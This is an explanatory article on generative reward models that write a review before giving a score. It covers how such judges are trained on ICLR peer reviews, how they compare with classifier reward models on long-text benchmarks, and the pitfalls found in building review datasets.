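# Generative reward models for scoring long documents: training a judge to write reviews before its verdict

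## What a review-writing judge is and what it is used for

A generative reward model is a language model that reads a document, writes a critique of it and ends with a verdict, usually a score. Developers use the score to train another language model or to pick the best of that model's outputs. Early versions mostly handled short texts such as chatbot answers and solutions to school mathematics problems. Since 2024, researchers have also used public peer reviews to train judges that review whole scientific papers.

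### Why training needs a scorer

A review-writing judge is a kind of reward model, which is any model that scores an output so that another model can learn from the score or a developer can select by it. Wu (2025) notes in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, that reward models are also called "verifiers" and "evaluators". They have two main uses. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In best-of-N selection, a model generates N candidates and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model that wrote them.

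Some tasks don't need a judge because code can check the answer, by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or running a program against its tests. Research on training with such automatic checks has mostly stayed with mathematics, code and logic puzzles, as *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) points out, because those areas have clean reference answers. A research paper or a short story has no reference answer. People can judge one, but not fast enough for a training run. So developers train a reward model on a limited number of human judgements and use it in place of further ones, which is why Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, call it a "scalable proxy for human judgments". A model trained to write using its scores learns whatever the reward model rewards, including its mistakes.

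The traditional design is the classifier reward model. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, describe how it works: take a pretrained language model, ignore the part that produces words, and attach a small layer that outputs one number. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, in which a person or a stronger model has marked one answer, $y^+$, as better than the other, $y^-$. Training adjusts the scoring function $r$ to minimise

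$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. A lead of 2 points, for example, corresponds to an 88% chance that the first answer is the preferred one. Only gaps matter in this formula, so a score of 3.7 has no meaning by itself. The model also has to do all its assessing in a single pass through the network, with nowhere to write down an intermediate finding.

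A generative reward model keeps the part of the language model that produces words and gives its judgement as text. "Judge" is a broader term for any language model that assesses text, whether trained for the job or only prompted. A closed-source judge is a prompted commercial model whose weights are not public.

A judge can score one document alone (pointwise) or choose between two (pairwise). This distinction is separate from the one between classifiers and generative judges. The classifier above, for example, learns from pairs but scores one answer at a time. A pairwise judge needs both long documents in its input, and comparing every pair of 16 drafts takes 120 judgements, while pointwise scoring takes 16.

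### A critique, then a score

Call the document $d$, the critique $c$ and the score $s$. The judge first samples a critique from the many it might write, then samples a score given both the document and that critique. The chance that a document ends up with a particular score is therefore an average over possible critiques:

$$p(s \mid d) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid d)\, p(s \mid d, c).$$

Summing over every possible critique is infeasible, so in practice one draws $K$ critiques and averages the resulting scores. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) does this with $K = 32$ for mathematics problems. The verdict is a "Yes" or "No" on whether a solution is correct, and the score is the probability the model gives to "Yes" after each critique, averaged over the 32.

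Suppose a paper's test data overlap with its training data. The judge misses the overlap in 70% of its critiques and gives a 6, and catches it in the other 30% and gives a 3. By the formula, the expected score is 5.1, although no single run gives that score. Two separate runs give the same score 58% of the time. This is the judge's repeatability, or how often it gives the same verdict on the same document. Averaging many runs makes the result steadier, but it settles on 5.1. If careful human reviewers would all give a 3, the average will be reliably wrong. Human agreement, meaning how close a judge's scores or rankings come to those of human reviewers, is a different property from repeatability, though the word "consistency" is often used for both.

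The judge writes a critique before its verdict in the hope that this lets it check a text step by step, with each finding available to the next step. Zhang and colleagues give an example from a set of school mathematics problems. Tim cancels a \$60 cable package and takes Netflix at \$10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost \$10 each, at 20% off for the bundle. The proposed solution missed the word "each" and priced the bundle at \$8. A classifier reward model gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative model calculated that the bundle costs \$16, marked the step as incorrect and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015. The example is hand-picked, so it illustrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how often it works.

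The other attraction is a readable reason. An author can act on "the baseline is too weak" and can do nothing with 0.31.

But the critique may not be the real cause of the score. In the formula, $s$ depends on $d$ as well as on $c$, because the judge still has the whole document in its input when it produces the score. The score may therefore follow from polished prose or a fashionable topic that the critique never mentions. A model that already leans towards a low score can also produce complaints to match. To make training data, Zhang and colleagues had a model check solutions step by step and kept only the critiques that ended in the right verdict. Many of those critiques were still poor, because a guess between yes and no is right half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of a sound critique. A more direct way to test whether the critique affects the score would be to change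 the critique, keep the document fixed and see whether the score changes.

### From prompted judges to CycleReviewer

The first review-writing judges were ordinary chat models with instructions. Zheng and colleagues named this approach "LLM-as-a-Judge" in 2023. The user supplies a scoring rubric, and the model reasons about how well a response meets it before giving a score. Ankner and colleagues observed that such judges were generally worse than classifier reward models at picking the better of two answers. Classifiers don't explain their scores, however, so several groups in 2024 tried to combine written explanations with the classifiers' accuracy.

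In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) used one language model to write a critique and a separate classifier reward model to score the answer with the critique appended. In August 2024, two papers combined both jobs in one model. Ankner and colleagues trained a model to write a critique and then score the answer through a numerical layer that takes both texts as input, a hybrid that Wu classes as "semi-scalar". They trained that layer on the model's own critiques rather than those of its stronger teacher model, so that the layer would get the same kind of text in training as in use. Zhang and colleagues used no numerical layer. Their model writes its verdict as a word after the critique, so it can learn to produce both through next-token prediction, the ordinary training method for language models.

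The work described so far concerned short answers. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to whole papers in *CycleResearcher*. They built one model, also called CycleResearcher, to write machine-learning papers, and another, CycleReviewer, to review them and provide scores for training the writer. They trained CycleReviewer by supervised fine-tuning, which means training a model to reproduce example outputs, in this case human reviews from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). For each paper, CycleReviewer writes reviews by several simulated reviewers, each with its own score, and then a senior reviewer's summary and a recommendation. The paper's overall score is the mean of the reviewers' scores.

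### What changes when the document is long

The solution to Tim's problem is five sentences long. In the dataset that Weng and colleagues assembled to train their writer, the target output is a paper and its outline, which together average 28,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). A mathematics verifier can check a solution line by line, but a reviewer of a paper has to choose what to mention, so two critiques of the same paper can both be accurate and share almost no points.

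The flaws are also harder to find, since a reader can detect many of them only by comparing different parts of the document. For example, an abstract may claim a result for all inputs, while a table in the middle averages over the easy ones and an appendix contains the exception. Judges also lack some of the evidence, because CycleReviewer takes only text and cannot see figures, and no judge can rerun a paper's experiments from its text.

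The scoring target also differs. An answer to the problem about Tim's savings is either correct or incorrect, but a paper's true quality is unknown, as Weng and colleagues acknowledge, and the best available substitute is what human reviewers said about it.

### How ICLR reviews a paper

ICLR is the natural source of training data because it is one of the few venues that publish their whole review process, including rejected papers, under a licence that allows reuse. Unless another source is cited, this account follows *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025).

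Each submission goes to between three and five reviewers, most often four. ICLR's 2024 guide tells them to ask what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated, whether the evidence supports the claims and how much the work matters. A review has text fields for a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions to the authors, followed by these numbers:

| Field | Scale | Meaning |
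|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1–4 | Whether the methods hold up and the evidence supports the central claims |
| Presentation | 1–4 | Quality of the writing and exposition |
| Contribution | 1–4 | Value of what the paper adds |
| Overall rating | 1–10 | The reviewer's recommendation |
| Confidence | 1–5 | How sure the reviewer is of the assessment |

On the three sub-scores, 1 means poor, 2 fair, 3 good and 4 excellent. For the overall rating, reviewers in 2024 and 2025 could choose only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reproduces the labels: 1 is a strong reject, 3 a reject, 5 marginally below the acceptance threshold, 6 marginally above it, 8 an accept and 10 a strong accept. The step from 5 to 6 therefore crosses the acceptance threshold, although it is numerically half the size of the step from 6 to 8, where both ratings are above the threshold. For 2026 the conference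 changed the options to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so that year's ratings aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

Authors then reply, and reviewers may revise their scores. In 2025, reviewers raised 23% of ratings, lowered about 1% and left the rest unchanged. The public site shows only the final version of each review, so a judge trained on these reviews learns the ratings as they stood after the discussion.

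Finally, an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, merges the reviews into one assessment called the meta-review. Under ICLR's 2024 guide for area chairs, the meta-review should describe the paper and its strengths and weaknesses, summarize the discussion, and give a justified recommendation to accept or reject. More senior chairs take part in the final decision. ICLR accepted about 31% of submissions in 2024 and 32% in 2025.

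Here is an invented review of an invented paper, in the 2024 format:

> Summary: The paper proposes a way to compress the record that a language model keeps of earlier text. It claims a fourfold saving in memory with no loss of accuracy on long documents.
>
> Strengths: The method is simple and needs no retraining. The paper is easy to follow.
>
> Weaknesses: The main results average over inputs of all lengths. According to the appendix, accuracy falls from 71% to 58% on inputs above 32,000 tokens, which contradicts the abstract. The only baseline is old.
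>
> Questions: Does accuracy still drop at twofold compression?
>
> Soundness: 2. Presentation: 3. Contribution: 2. Rating: 5. Confidence: 4.

In the notation above, the paper is $d$, the four text fields are $c$ and the rating is $s$. Suppose two other reviewers, neither of whom mentions the appendix, give the paper a 6 and an 8. The mean is 6.3, which is above the acceptance threshold, but an area chair who checks the appendix might well reject the paper anyway.

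Spreads like this are common. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) reports intraclass correlations for ICLR 2024 of 0.16 for soundness and 0.19 for contribution. Roughly, less than a fifth of the variation in these scores comes from differences between papers, and the rest comes from differences between reviewers of the same paper. Papers with equal scores also had different chances of acceptance depending on their topic, according to *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026), which analyzed 50,289 ICLR papers.

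The disagreement matters most near the acceptance threshold, where many papers have similar ratings. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) modelled ICLR 2026 as accepting the papers with the highest mean ratings. Under that model, about 30% of the decisions would have flipped if one randomly chosen reviewer per paper had changed their rating by one level.

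## Choosing between a bare score and a written critique

With a large set of papers, reviews and ratings, a model can be trained to output only the rating, as a classifier reward model, or to write the review first. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), generative judges provide readable reasons, allow step-by-step checking, and hold up better on data unlike their training data. The evidence for long texts is more limited, and a good deal of it favours the bare score.

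### A benchmark made of long answers

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It covers more than 20 reward models, tested on responses that average about 3,000 tokens and occasionally exceed 30,000. The paper reports 1,816 items, but the counts for its five tasks add up to 1,584. The tasks are question answering, answering from retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. In the first four, the judge has to pick the best of four responses, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. In mathematics, it chooses between a correct and an incorrect solution, so guessing would succeed half the time.

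For mathematics, the researchers could check which solutions were correct. For the other four tasks, the labels came from other models. GPT-4o wrote weighted scoring criteria for each prompt and scored every response against them. The researchers then grouped one response with three that had scored lower, and kept the group only if Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed that the first was clearly better than each of the others. So on these four tasks the benchmark measures agreement with two language models, which may or may not track agreement with humans.

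When Huang and colleagues later tested GPT-4o as an ordinary judge, it picked the labelled winner on only 57% of the writing items and 47% of the question-answering items. Gemini's filtering may explain part of the disagreement with the labels, but GPT-4o probably also gives rather different verdicts with and without a checklist made for the prompt.

Skywork's 3-billion-parameter classifier had the highest overall score, 74.9%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 at 74.4%. Its rank depends heavily on question answering, where it scored 87.5% against GPT-4.1's 58.0%. It trailed GPT-4.1 by 13 points on answers from retrieved documents and by 8 on chat. This is unusual because every listed model outside the same Skywork series did better with retrieved documents than on question answering. The strong results for classifiers don't depend on this one model, though. Two 70-billion-parameter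 classifiers scored 74.4% and 73.9% overall and had the two best results on writing, at 81.6% and 83.1%.

Generative judges did best on mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 90.2% and Claude Opus 4 80.1%, while most classifiers scored around 70%. Huang and colleagues credit the written reasoning, and the example of Tim's subscriptions fits that explanation because the judge had to work out a price. But the 3-billion-parameter classifier (78.7%) did slightly better than GPT-4.1 (78.4%).

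### Tied scores and unusable verdicts

The generative judges got those results by looking at all the candidate responses together and picking the best. When Huang and colleagues asked the same models to score each response separately, accuracy collapsed:

| Judge | Picks the best response | Scores each response separately |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.6% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6% | 40.8% |
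| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.2% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 41.1% |

(Claude Opus 4 also fell, from 74.4% to 58.9%, but its five task scores in scoring mode average about 73%, so at least one of the printed numbers must be wrong.)

Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to ties, because they count an item as an error if any worse response ties with the best one. A generative judge often gives similar responses the same score, whereas a classifier outputs a decimal number and almost never does. Suppose a generative judge never scores a worse response above the best, but each of the three worse responses has a 15% chance of tying with it. The judge then gets $0.85^3$, or 61%, of the items right.

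The penalty therefore comes partly from how the benchmark counts ties. Giving two drafts an 8 is a milder fault than preferring the worse one, and a benchmark that broke ties at random would give the judge partial credit. But ties are still a practical problem. Pointwise scoring is the natural choice for long papers, and a judge that learns ICLR's overall rating has only six values to choose from. In best-of-N selection, a tie at the top leaves the choice to chance, and in reinforcement learning, equal scores give the writer nothing to learn from.

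One way to break ties is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. Suppose a judge gives two papers a 6. For the first, it assigned 70% to 6 and 30% to 8, and for the second, 70% to 6 and 30% to 5. The expected scores are 6.6 and 5.7, which separates the papers without further training. Averaging the scores from several critiques also produces finer values.

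Fine-tuned judges had a more basic problem, which was that many of their outputs contained no usable verdict at all. Huang and colleagues tested three open models that their developers had trained specifically for judging:

| Fine-tuned judge | Invalid when picking the best | Invalid when scoring separately |
|---|---|---|
| RISE-Judge (32B) | 23.3% | 46.7% |
| Selene-1-Mini (8B) | 7.9% | 71.2% |
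| Skywork-Critic (8B) | 68.8% | 73.9% |

Huang and colleagues think such models fail because they have overfitted to choosing between two responses. If so, the training format is at fault, and a builder can avoid the problem by training the judge on exactly the kind of verdict it will have to give. A classifier can't fail this way because it has no verdict format to learn.

### Finding a planted error

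An overall accuracy figure doesn't show whether a judge has read the whole text. To test this, Huang and colleagues planted errors at known places. They took 100 non-mathematics prompts from the benchmark and had Gemini 2.5 write responses of eight lengths from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They made two versions of each text, inserting a false statement or a harmful phrase in one and a true or harmless counterpart at the same place in the other. Each text had one insertion point per 1,000 tokens. This produced 7,200 pairs in which the two versions differ only in the inserted material, and the judge should prefer the clean version.

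They tested one model of each form. GPT-4o did well on texts of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally got worse as they grew longer. It also missed more errors in the middle of a text than near the beginning or end, a weakness that earlier work had called "lost in the middle". The classifier, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, was much less sensitive to length, but its accuracy depended on the error's position and was highest near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the two texts in each of its training pairs open with the same prompt and differ only later. Another possible reason is that such classifiers usually compute their score from the network's state at the last token.

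A planted false statement is easy to catch because a reader can recognise it from the sentence itself and the few around it. A judge would have to compare two distant passages to catch the contradiction between the abstract and the appendix in the invented review above, and neither model was tested on a flaw like that. GPT-4o is more than two years old, so the size of its decline is weak evidence about current models.

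Huang and colleagues also tested whether a judge of long texts needs to be trained on long texts. They built 30,000 preference pairs, split them into four groups by length, and fine-tuned both forms of reward model on each group. The classifiers scored about the same regardless of which group they were trained on. The generative judges tended to do better after training on longer texts, and those built on Qwen models did much better than those built on Llama models.

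They don't isolate the cause. A plausible one is that a generative judge has more to learn than a classifier, which only has to put two scores in the right order. The judge has to find the relevant passages, write about them and finish with a verdict in the right form, and practice on short texts may not prepare it to do all this after reading 8,000 tokens.

### Long answers and long contexts

A related problem offers some support for this explanation. The text being judged is long in Long-form RewardBench, but a judge may also have to assess short text based on long source material, such as two brief answers about the termination clause in a 200-page contract. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this situation with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and the confusingly similar name Long-RewardBench. They created the weaker answers by, for example, removing the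 relevant document or cutting off part of the source before a model responded.

In Tang and colleagues' first experiment, four generative judges compared pairs of answers on two tasks, questions about a single document and a synthetic reasoning exercise. Most did well with less than 1,000 tokens of context, but at 4,000 tokens all four scored below 50%, worse than chance. Poor judgement alone would not normally produce scores that low. Tang and colleagues found that the models often broke the required output format or ignored the context, and sometimes wrote an explanation that supported one answer and then chose the other.

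Across all tasks, the effect of length was less uniform. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 74.9% at 4,000 tokens to 36.5% at 128,000, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 57.9% to 80.9%. Gemini's rise shows that the collapse isn't inherent in generative judging, though longer contexts aren't necessarily easier, because the mix of tasks changes with length.

Tang and colleagues repaired much of the damage by training the judge in two stages. The first stage required reliable example judgements on very long inputs, which even strong models have trouble producing. So they had a strong model judge the answers using only the relevant passages, then put the irrelevant text back and trained the judge on the full context paired with those judgements. In the second stage, they trained it to prefer judgements whose explanation matched the verdict over ones whose explanation contradicted it.

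On pairs with contexts of 4,000 tokens or more, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose from 38.4% to 53.6% after the first stage and 62.1% after the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 61.1%. The same approach improved two classifiers by only about 2 points, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the classifiers' already high accuracy and a long training set that was small by classifier standards. Much of what the generative judges learned was also to correct format errors and align their explanations, and classifiers have neither problem.

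A judge of scientific papers has to evaluate a long text and write a short critique that is faithful to it. For example, a review ignores the context if it complains that a baseline is missing when it is in the appendix.

### Does writing the reasons improve the verdict?

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the critique, because the classifiers and generative judges differ in size, training data and developer. A fair test would train the same model on the same data, with and without written critiques. Two groups have run this test, both on fairly short texts.

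*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses stories, averaging 550 words, from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts. In each pair, the preferred story is the one that received clearly more upvotes, and the researchers balanced the pairs so that a judge couldn't score well by choosing the longer story. They trained reward models on 43,827 pairs and tested them on another 2,480. The best classifier agreed with the upvotes on 78% of pairs, and a model that answered only "A" or "B" did almost exactly as well. When the model learned to write its reasoning before the answer, accuracy fell to 72%, slightly below the 73% of the best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

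Fein and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning adds noise to judgments of literary taste. But the problem may be the particular reasoning their model learned. It was trained to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1, which agreed with the upvotes on only 70% of pairs when it acted as a judge itself. The experiment therefore shows that imitating a mediocre judge's reasoning can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't test reasoning that was rewarded in training for reaching the right verdict. Larger versions of the reasoning model also did better, reaching up to 74%, while the model that answers only "A" or "B" didn't improve significantly with size.

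The other matched test is by Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on the same set of preference pairs. Both received a list of criteria for each prompt. One wrote an evaluation of each response against the criteria before choosing, and the other chose immediately. The test tasks come from RewardBench and its successor, widely used benchmarks of mostly short answers:

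| Task | Verdict only, one vote | Written evaluation, one vote | Verdict only, five votes | Written evaluation, five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.9% | 89.8% | 91.6% | 91.8% |
| Hard chat pairs | 67.2% | 69.8% | 67.4% | 70.5% |
| Precise instructions | 35.9% | 31.9% | 41.6% | 45.0% |
| Staying on topic | 85.2% | 77.9% | 86.6% | 81.1% |

With a single judgement, the judge that wrote no critique did better on three of the four tasks. Taking the majority of five judgements helped the critique-writing judge more on every task, presumably because its judgements vary more between runs, which gives the vote more to correct. It still trailed by 5 points on staying on topic. Writing a critique helped most when the judge had to check specific requirements or distinguish between two deliberately similar answers.

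*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the most striking result in favour of writing before the verdict. It tests judges on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, with factual and grammatical errors and large differences in length screened out so that the judges had only originality, style and emotional effect to go on. Four classifiers averaged 52.7% accuracy, barely above chance, while a generative model trained to reason before its verdict reached 81.8%.

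That comparison, on English alone, is between the best of three reasoning models and an average for classifiers. The other two reasoning models scored 56.8% and 62.5% on English, and all three average about 65% over both languages. The models were also trained on different data, and one of the classifiers was built to judge mathematics. Two of the classifiers have identical English results in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Among prompted judges, those with explicit reasoning did no better than the rest. The 12-point average advantage is worth taking seriously, but there is only weak evidence that the reasoning caused it.

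Training data may well matter more than the form of the judge. In *From Coarse to Fine*, Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026) removed some of the explicit requirements from writing prompts, had a model answer the shortened prompts, and treated those answers as worse than ones written for the full prompts. A 7-billion-parameter classifier trained on such pairs ranked answers by how many requirements they met, with a correlation of 94.6 out of 100 with the correct order. Qwen2.5-72B, a prompted model ten times its size, scored 93.6. Two off-the-shelf Skywork classifiers scored 75.4 and 82.5, below a prompted 7-billion-parameter judge at 85.4. The test favours the trained classifier because Ren and colleagues built the test items the same way as its training pairs. Still, a bare score can evidently capture a specific kind of flaw when the training pairs isolate it.

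### Matching the form to the job

On short texts, the classifier's big advantage is that it needs less computation. The written evaluations in Yuan and colleagues' tests were 580 to 720 tokens each, often longer than the answer being judged, and the model has to generate them one token at a time. Judging 716 chat pairs five times this way took 540 seconds on eight GPUs. Yuan and colleagues propose doing the intermediate reasoning in a short series of numerical states instead of words. This cut the time to 88 seconds and kept average accuracy about the same, but reading the reasons then requires a separate model to turn the states back into text.

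This advantage shrinks with long documents. Both kinds of judge have to read the entire paper, and if it is 28,000 tokens long, a 650-token critique adds only about 2% more tokens, although each token takes longer to generate than to read. The judge can also read a paper once and write several critiques from that reading. The extra computation becomes substantial again if the judge writes multiple full reviews for every draft in a long training run.

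Ties also favour the classifier, but they are easy to fix. The evidence so far offers little support for generating critiques when a developer needs to rank thousands of drafts by general quality and will never read the reasons.

A written critique is worth generating if someone will use it. Yuan and colleagues gave a model 240 answers to revise. Without feedback, 34% of its revisions met every criterion on a hidden list, compared with 57% when it had the judge's written evaluation. Some of that gain must come from the evaluation revealing what was on the list, but a large part of a review's purpose is to tell the writer what the reader wants.

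For papers, the choice depends mostly on the kind of flaw the judge has to find. If it has to recognise fluent prose or a missing section, a classifier with suitable training pairs may be enough. If it has to recalculate a figure or compare a claim with a table, the results on mathematics favour a judge that can write down intermediate steps. Applying those results to papers is an extrapolation, since none of the tests above used long documents with contradictions planted between distant parts.

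Developers can combine the two forms. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines a scalar reward model with a generative one for efficiency, and *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) jointly trains a model that writes a rationale and a scalar model that scores it, so that the rationale improves the score. For a judge of papers, a written review is the sensible default, because authors need it and many flaws take work to establish. A plain classifier would still be worth training on the same ratings, because if it predicts human scores just as well, the critique adds an explanation but doesn't improve accuracy.

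## Fine-tuning the judge on human reviews

Supervised fine-tuning on human reviews is the usual way to train a review-writing judge, and three groups have published detailed recipes. CycleReviewer came first, followed by OpenReviewer (Idahl and Ahmadi, 2024) and DeepReviewer (Zhu, Weng and colleagues, 2025, in *DeepReview*).

| | CycleReviewer | OpenReviewer | DeepReviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences | ICLR 2024 | ICLR and NeurIPS from 2022 | ICLR 2024 and 2025 |
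| Training data | 4,189 papers | About 79,000 reviews | 13,378 papers |
| Base model | Mistral-Large-2 (123B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Phi-4 (14B) |
| Weights trained | Small low-rank additions | All | All |
| Target text | Human reviews | Human reviews | Human reviews rewritten and extended by other models |
| One output | Several reviews, then a summary and decision | One review | Up to a full chain of novelty check, reviews, evidence check and verdict |

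### Collecting papers and reviews

Weng and colleagues built their dataset, Review-5k, from ICLR 2024 alone so that one reviewing standard would apply to every paper. It contains 4,991 papers and over 16,000 reviews. They assigned 4,189 papers to training and 782 to testing, which leaves 20 unaccounted for.

To get more data, Idahl and Ahmadi downloaded 36,000 papers and 141,000 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. They removed unusually long and short texts and kept only reviews whose writers had rated their confidence at roughly "confident, but not absolutely certain" or higher. These filters removed 44% of the reviews, leaving about 79,000.

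Larger collections now exist. *ReviewArena* has 51,529 papers and 196,099 reviews from seven venues. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 184,857 pairs of reviews and author replies for InternReviewer, the reviewing model in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*.

Builders also have to choose which version of each paper to use, because authors revise their papers during the discussion and again after acceptance. *Re²* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that most review datasets may contain the revised version. Suppose a reviewer complains that a baseline is missing and the authors add it. If the dataset pairs the old review with the new paper, the judge learns to report that a baseline is missing when the paper includes it.

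To get the version that reviewers read, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues looked up each conference's submission deadline and took the last version uploaded before it. Idahl and Ahmadi downloaded the earliest version they could get. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues do not list Review-5k or DeepReview-13K, the dataset behind DeepReviewer, among the datasets that guarantee original submissions. Both use LaTeX source files from arXiv where possible, and the arXiv version may differ from the one the reviewers read.

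The final version of a paper can also reveal the verdict, because accepted ICLR papers have a page header saying they were published at the conference. A judge that sees this header in training could learn to predict acceptance from it. Su and colleagues remove author names, affiliations and acknowledgements from every paper. Anyone building a judge should also check for the header.

### Converting papers and cutting them down

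LaTeX source preserves equations and tables. Without it, developers have to convert a PDF to text, and if the conversion shifts a column in a results table, the judge reads false results. Idahl and Ahmadi chose Marker for the conversion partly because it handles equations and tables accurately. Their online demo shows users the converted text so they can correct it before requesting a review.

Most of the papers that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues collected are between 6,000 and 16,000 tokens long, and most reviews are between 300 and 1,100. Current models can easily read inputs this long, but training on them takes a lot of memory, so developers look for parts to cut. Idahl and Ahmadi discard the appendices and keep the references. Su and colleagues discard both, on the grounds that conferences don't require reviewers to read appendices.

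But many reviewers read appendices anyway. The main complaint in the invented review from the first section relies on two accuracy figures from the appendix. If a developer removes the appendix and keeps the review, those figures appear in the training target but nowhere in the input. The model can then learn only that reviews tend to contain such numbers, which encourages it to make some up. Keeping the appendix avoids this problem. The developer could instead delete review comments that the remaining text doesn't support, but a person or a program would first have to identify them.

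### The output format

Each training example in Review-5K covers one paper and follows the layout shown on the dataset card. The system prompt is an instruction to act as an expert academic reviewer, the next message contains the paper, and the model's target reply contains the reviews. Each review has the text fields of the ICLR form, then the three sub-scores and the overall rating. Weng and colleagues ordered the reviews from the lowest rating to the highest. The senior reviewer's summary, with the decision, follows the last review. The dataset also stores the ratings and the decision separately, so a program can compare them with the model's verdict. Its licence forbids using the data in real peer-review systems.

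OpenReviewer learns to write one review at a time. A paper with four usable reviews appears in four training examples, with the same input and four different targets. The prompt includes the conference's blank review form, which lets one model learn from conferences whose forms have different fields and rating scales. A user can also edit the form to get a review with other sections.

### What the training rewards

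Let $x$ be the prompt, including the paper, and let $y_1, \dots, y_T$ be the tokens of the target text. Supervised fine-tuning minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the target before token $t$. The model loses more the less probability it gave to the token that the reviewer actually wrote.

This formula gives the verdict very little weight. If a target contains four reviews of 700 tokens each, the four overall ratings make up about 0.14% of the terms in the sum. A model can reduce its loss much further by learning how reviewers phrase things than by learning how they score.

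The formula also ignores the distance between ratings. When the reviewer gave a 6, only the probability of "6" counts, so a model that puts all its remaining probability on 5 does no better than one that puts it on 1. If half the reviewers of similar papers give a 5 and half give an 8, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces that split. Some of the reviewers' disagreement will therefore become variation in the judge's ratings when it scores the same paper more than once.

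Weng and colleagues used low-rank fine-tuning to make training a 123-billion-parameter model practical. The method freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, giving $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, thin matrices of rank 64 contain about 524,000 numbers, or 3% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. The variant they used, LoRA-GA, chooses starting values for $A$ and $B$ using the model's gradients.

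They trained on eight H100 GPUs for 12 epochs (passes through the data), in batches of 32 examples. This is only about 1,600 updates, but each review is used 12 times, which increases the risk that the model memorises it. They also released smaller versions based on Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Idahl and Ahmadi updated all the weights of their 8-billion-parameter model and made only three passes over a much larger dataset. Training took 34 hours on 64 A100 GPUs. Before fine-tuning, the model gave test papers an average of 8.1 out of 10. Afterwards the average was 5.4, the same as the human reviewers'. The judge had clearly learned how strict reviewers are in general, but the matching average doesn't show that it can tell better papers from worse ones, because a model that gave every paper a 5.4 would have the same average.

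### DeepReviewer's reconstructed reasoning

A published review contains a reviewer's conclusions and little of the work behind them. Someone who writes that a paper lacks novelty may have spent an hour searching for earlier work, and the review may mention none of it. Zhu and colleagues used other language models to fill in these steps, starting from the real reviews, author replies and scores. Their pipeline has three stages:

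1. For the novelty check, Qwen-2.5-72B writes three research questions about the paper, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking analyses its aims, methods and experiments. A smaller model turns the questions into search terms and retrieves about 60 related papers. A ranking model keeps the 10 most relevant, and another model uses them to write a report on the paper's originality.
2. Qwen rewrites each human review in light of the authors' reply, using details from the reply to turn criticisms into specific technical suggestions.
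3. Gemini looks for evidence in the paper for each review comment and assigns it a confidence level. Qwen then combines the original meta-review, the reviews and the results of this check into a new meta-review.

Qwen also screened the finished examples for contradictions and missing fields. Because it had written much of the text, the screening probably catches these problems better than it catches incorrect content.

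The rewritten reviews are more useful to authors than a bare complaint, but they draw on the authors' replies. The invented reviewer asked whether accuracy still drops at twofold compression. If the authors replied that it doesn't, the rewritten review might recommend adding the twofold results to the main table. The judge has to learn to give this advice from the paper alone. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may miss some of the complexity of real reviewing.

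They fine-tuned Phi-4 on these examples for 23,500 steps in batches of 16. To let users trade depth for cost, they cropped each reasoning chain to make three versions, and an instruction in the prompt selects which one the model produces:

| Mode | What the model writes | Approximate output |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | The final assessment and scores | 3,000 tokens |
| Standard | Several reviews and the evidence check, then the final assessment | 8,000 tokens |
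| Best | The whole chain, including a novelty check with a live literature search | 14,500 tokens |

The extra writing modestly improves the judge's agreement with human ratings. The rank correlation rose from 0.326 in fast mode to 0.355 in best mode, which used nearly five times as many output tokens.

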